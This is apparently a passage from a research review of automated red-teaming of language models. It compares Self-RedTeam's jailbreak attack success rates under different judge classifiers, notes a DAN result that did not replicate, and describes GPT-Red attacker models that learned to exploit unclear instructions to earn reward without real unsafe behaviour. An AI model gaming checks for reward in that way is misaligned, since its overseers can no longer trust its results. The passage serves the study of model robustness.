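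Liu and colleagues offer good evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains don't depend entirely on WildGuard. Training with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, lowered attack success on WildJailbreak to 44.1%, slightly better than the 48.9% with WildGuard. Self-RedTeam also improved robustness to PAIR and X-Teaming when other judges scored the responses. Two classifiers can still make the same mistakes, and one result differed in another test. The original paper reports that DAN's success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39.0% to 22.2%. When Paulus and colleagues tested the released model using GPT-4o to judge harm, they found 36.3% both before and after training. The released model may differ from the one in the paper, but the gain on DAN needs confirmation.

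Some of GPT-Red's training tasks use a program instead of a language-model judge, for example to check whether the defender revealed a secret number. Even on these tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers learned to exploit unclear instructions so that a reasonable answer failed the check. The attacker then earns a reward even though the defender has done nothing unsafe.
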